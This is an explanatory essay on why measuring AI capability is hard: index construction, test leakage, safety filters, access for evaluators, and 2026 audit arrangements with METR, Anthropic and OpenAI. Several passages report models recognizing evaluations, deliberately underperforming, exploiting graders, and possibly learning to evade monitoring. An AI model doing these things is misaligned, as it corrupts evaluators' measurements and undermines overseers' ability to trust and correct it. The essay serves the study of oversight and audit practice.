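No single test covers both old and new models, because the old ones score near zero on hard tests and the new ones near 100 percent on easy tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index links many tests through the models they have in common. It gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each test *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

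$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50 percent, one at 150 would score 73 percent, and one at 170 would score 95 percent. Raising capability from 170 to 180 would add only 3 percentage points. The index therefore depends on harder tests to distinguish the best models, and any errors in those tests affect the index too. It also reflects the kinds of tasks that people have turned into tests, mostly ones with answers that a program can check.

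Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. Tests can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better, because nobody has a scale on which one extra point always means the same gain in ability. Suppose three successive models score 130, 140 and 160. Progress seems to have sped up, but rescoring the last model as 150 would keep the same order and remove the acceleration. Epoch's formula does give a point a fixed meaning, as a change in the odds of success on a given test, but each point is not necessarily equally useful in real work.

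The objection matters because METR used Anthropic's version of the index for its most discussed finding of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's cautions, including that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures easily checked tasks, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

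### Leaked questions, filters and missing tasks

A model that saw the test questions during training can score well from memory. Keeping the questions unpublished helps, but outsiders testing a closed model through an API have to send them to the developer's servers. OpenAI also commissioned and owns the 300 core problems in FrontierMath and can see all of them, with solutions, except for a holdout set, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained its models on the problems, but outsiders can't rule it out from the score. They would learn more by comparing a model's results on the holdout problems with its results on the rest.

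Models may also recognize that they are being tested. METR found that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR could see this because OpenAI had given it the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers usually don't get. Recognition matters most for tests of behavior, such as whether a model breaks rules, since the model may follow them only when it detects a test. A model that recognizes a test can also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a thezvi review of the version OpenAI released in November, includes both deliberate underperformance and exploiting the grader among its concerns, though a review is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

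Safeguards cause a different error, because a model that refuses a request scores the same as one that can't carry it out. In November SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 percent, and Astra was third with 9.6. But Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that safety filters lowered both scores. Without the three fields where the filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and alignment), Astra comes first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to its looser filters. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version that the public can't buy, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

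Long tasks are scarce because people have to do them first to establish how long they take. Timing three people on each of 50 forty-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, or $600,000 at $100 an hour, before anyone tested a model. Testers can estimate the human time instead, as METR did for its new long tasks, but any error in the estimate then carries over to the horizon.

### Models that outsiders can't use

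Public tests miss any model that a company keeps for itself. Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models in 2026, and METR's report calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated its own acceleration at 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model. METR estimated 1.9 because it included the unreleased models. The difference is well within the error range, but an outsider who tested only released models would be measuring a company's ability as it was some months earlier.

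In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Anyone can use Lean to confirm that the conclusion of such a proof follows from its stated assumptions. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem and search the literature to see whether the result is new. Experts have to check manuscripts without a Lean proof line by line.

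Those checks can show that the manuscripts contain correct and original mathematics, which sets a minimum for what the model and the people working with it achieved. They don't measure how often the model fails, because that depends on how many problems it tried. Producing 722 correct manuscripts would be a 72 percent success rate if it tried 1,000 problems, but 0.7 percent if it tried 100,000. The manuscripts alone also don't show how much computing each result took, how much the researchers helped, or how capable the model is in fields such as cybersecurity, where a company would have good reason not to publish the output.

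In November, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported an even larger claim, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. It also reported that Anthropic had cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter report does not establish such a result, but outsiders with the complete Lean file could check the proof without access to the model.

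### How much access is enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who can only send questions and read answers will miss serious problems. Testers with access to the weights could search far more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful outputs, examine the model's internal calculations, and retrain it to see what abilities its safeguards hide. With training records, they could also check whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

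The problem is clearest with rare failures. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A tester who runs 1,000 trials without a failure can exclude only rates above about 0.3 percent. At a million uses a day, a 0.3 percent rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. Even the 0.3 percent limit holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently in tests. METR made the related point about Sol that if later models seem better behaved, evaluators need deep access to internal systems to tell whether the models have improved or have learned to evade monitoring.

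Public testing still makes it harder for companies to exaggerate. Reuel and Hardy noticed that OpenAI had changed Astra's published hallucination rate, the share of answers containing invented facts, from 4.2 to 2.0 percent and then changed it back. OpenAI measured a rate of 12.2 percent for Sol and 4.2 percent for Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 92 and 51 percent. Both found a large improvement, but a customer who saw only OpenAI's figures would have expected Astra to be far more reliable than it was on the independent test. Other firms can repeat such tests without the developer's permission, and the developer can't edit the results.

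Evaluators with deeper access had less freedom to publish. METR worked under these terms in 2026:

| Subject | What METR received | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | API access, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning | OpenAI reviewed the post and could block conclusions based on private information |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | API access for ten business days | Anthropic could review and edit the summary |
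| Anthropic's research speed (August to October) | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Anthropic could redact private information |

METR (2026) based its Opus 5.5 tests on only five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment.

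The access did lead to a finding that public tests could not have supported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. So METR was willing to disagree with a company whose cooperation it needed, although outsiders can't check which was right.

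### What had arrived by December

In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic has said that six METR staff will get "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. The magazine considers this far short of the independence required of bank examiners. By early December, thezvi noted, OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluation. Neither company's embedded evaluators appear to have published a report by then. METR's November report doesn't count, because McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluators.

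Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers began to apply in August 2026, but as of early December the Commission doesn't appear to have published an evaluation under them.

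In the United States, rules for independent audits were still being developed in state laws, in Congress and in agreements with the White House. In a second essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed five elements he wanted in federal legislation. Mother Jones reported in November that access for groups such as METR still depended on company policy.
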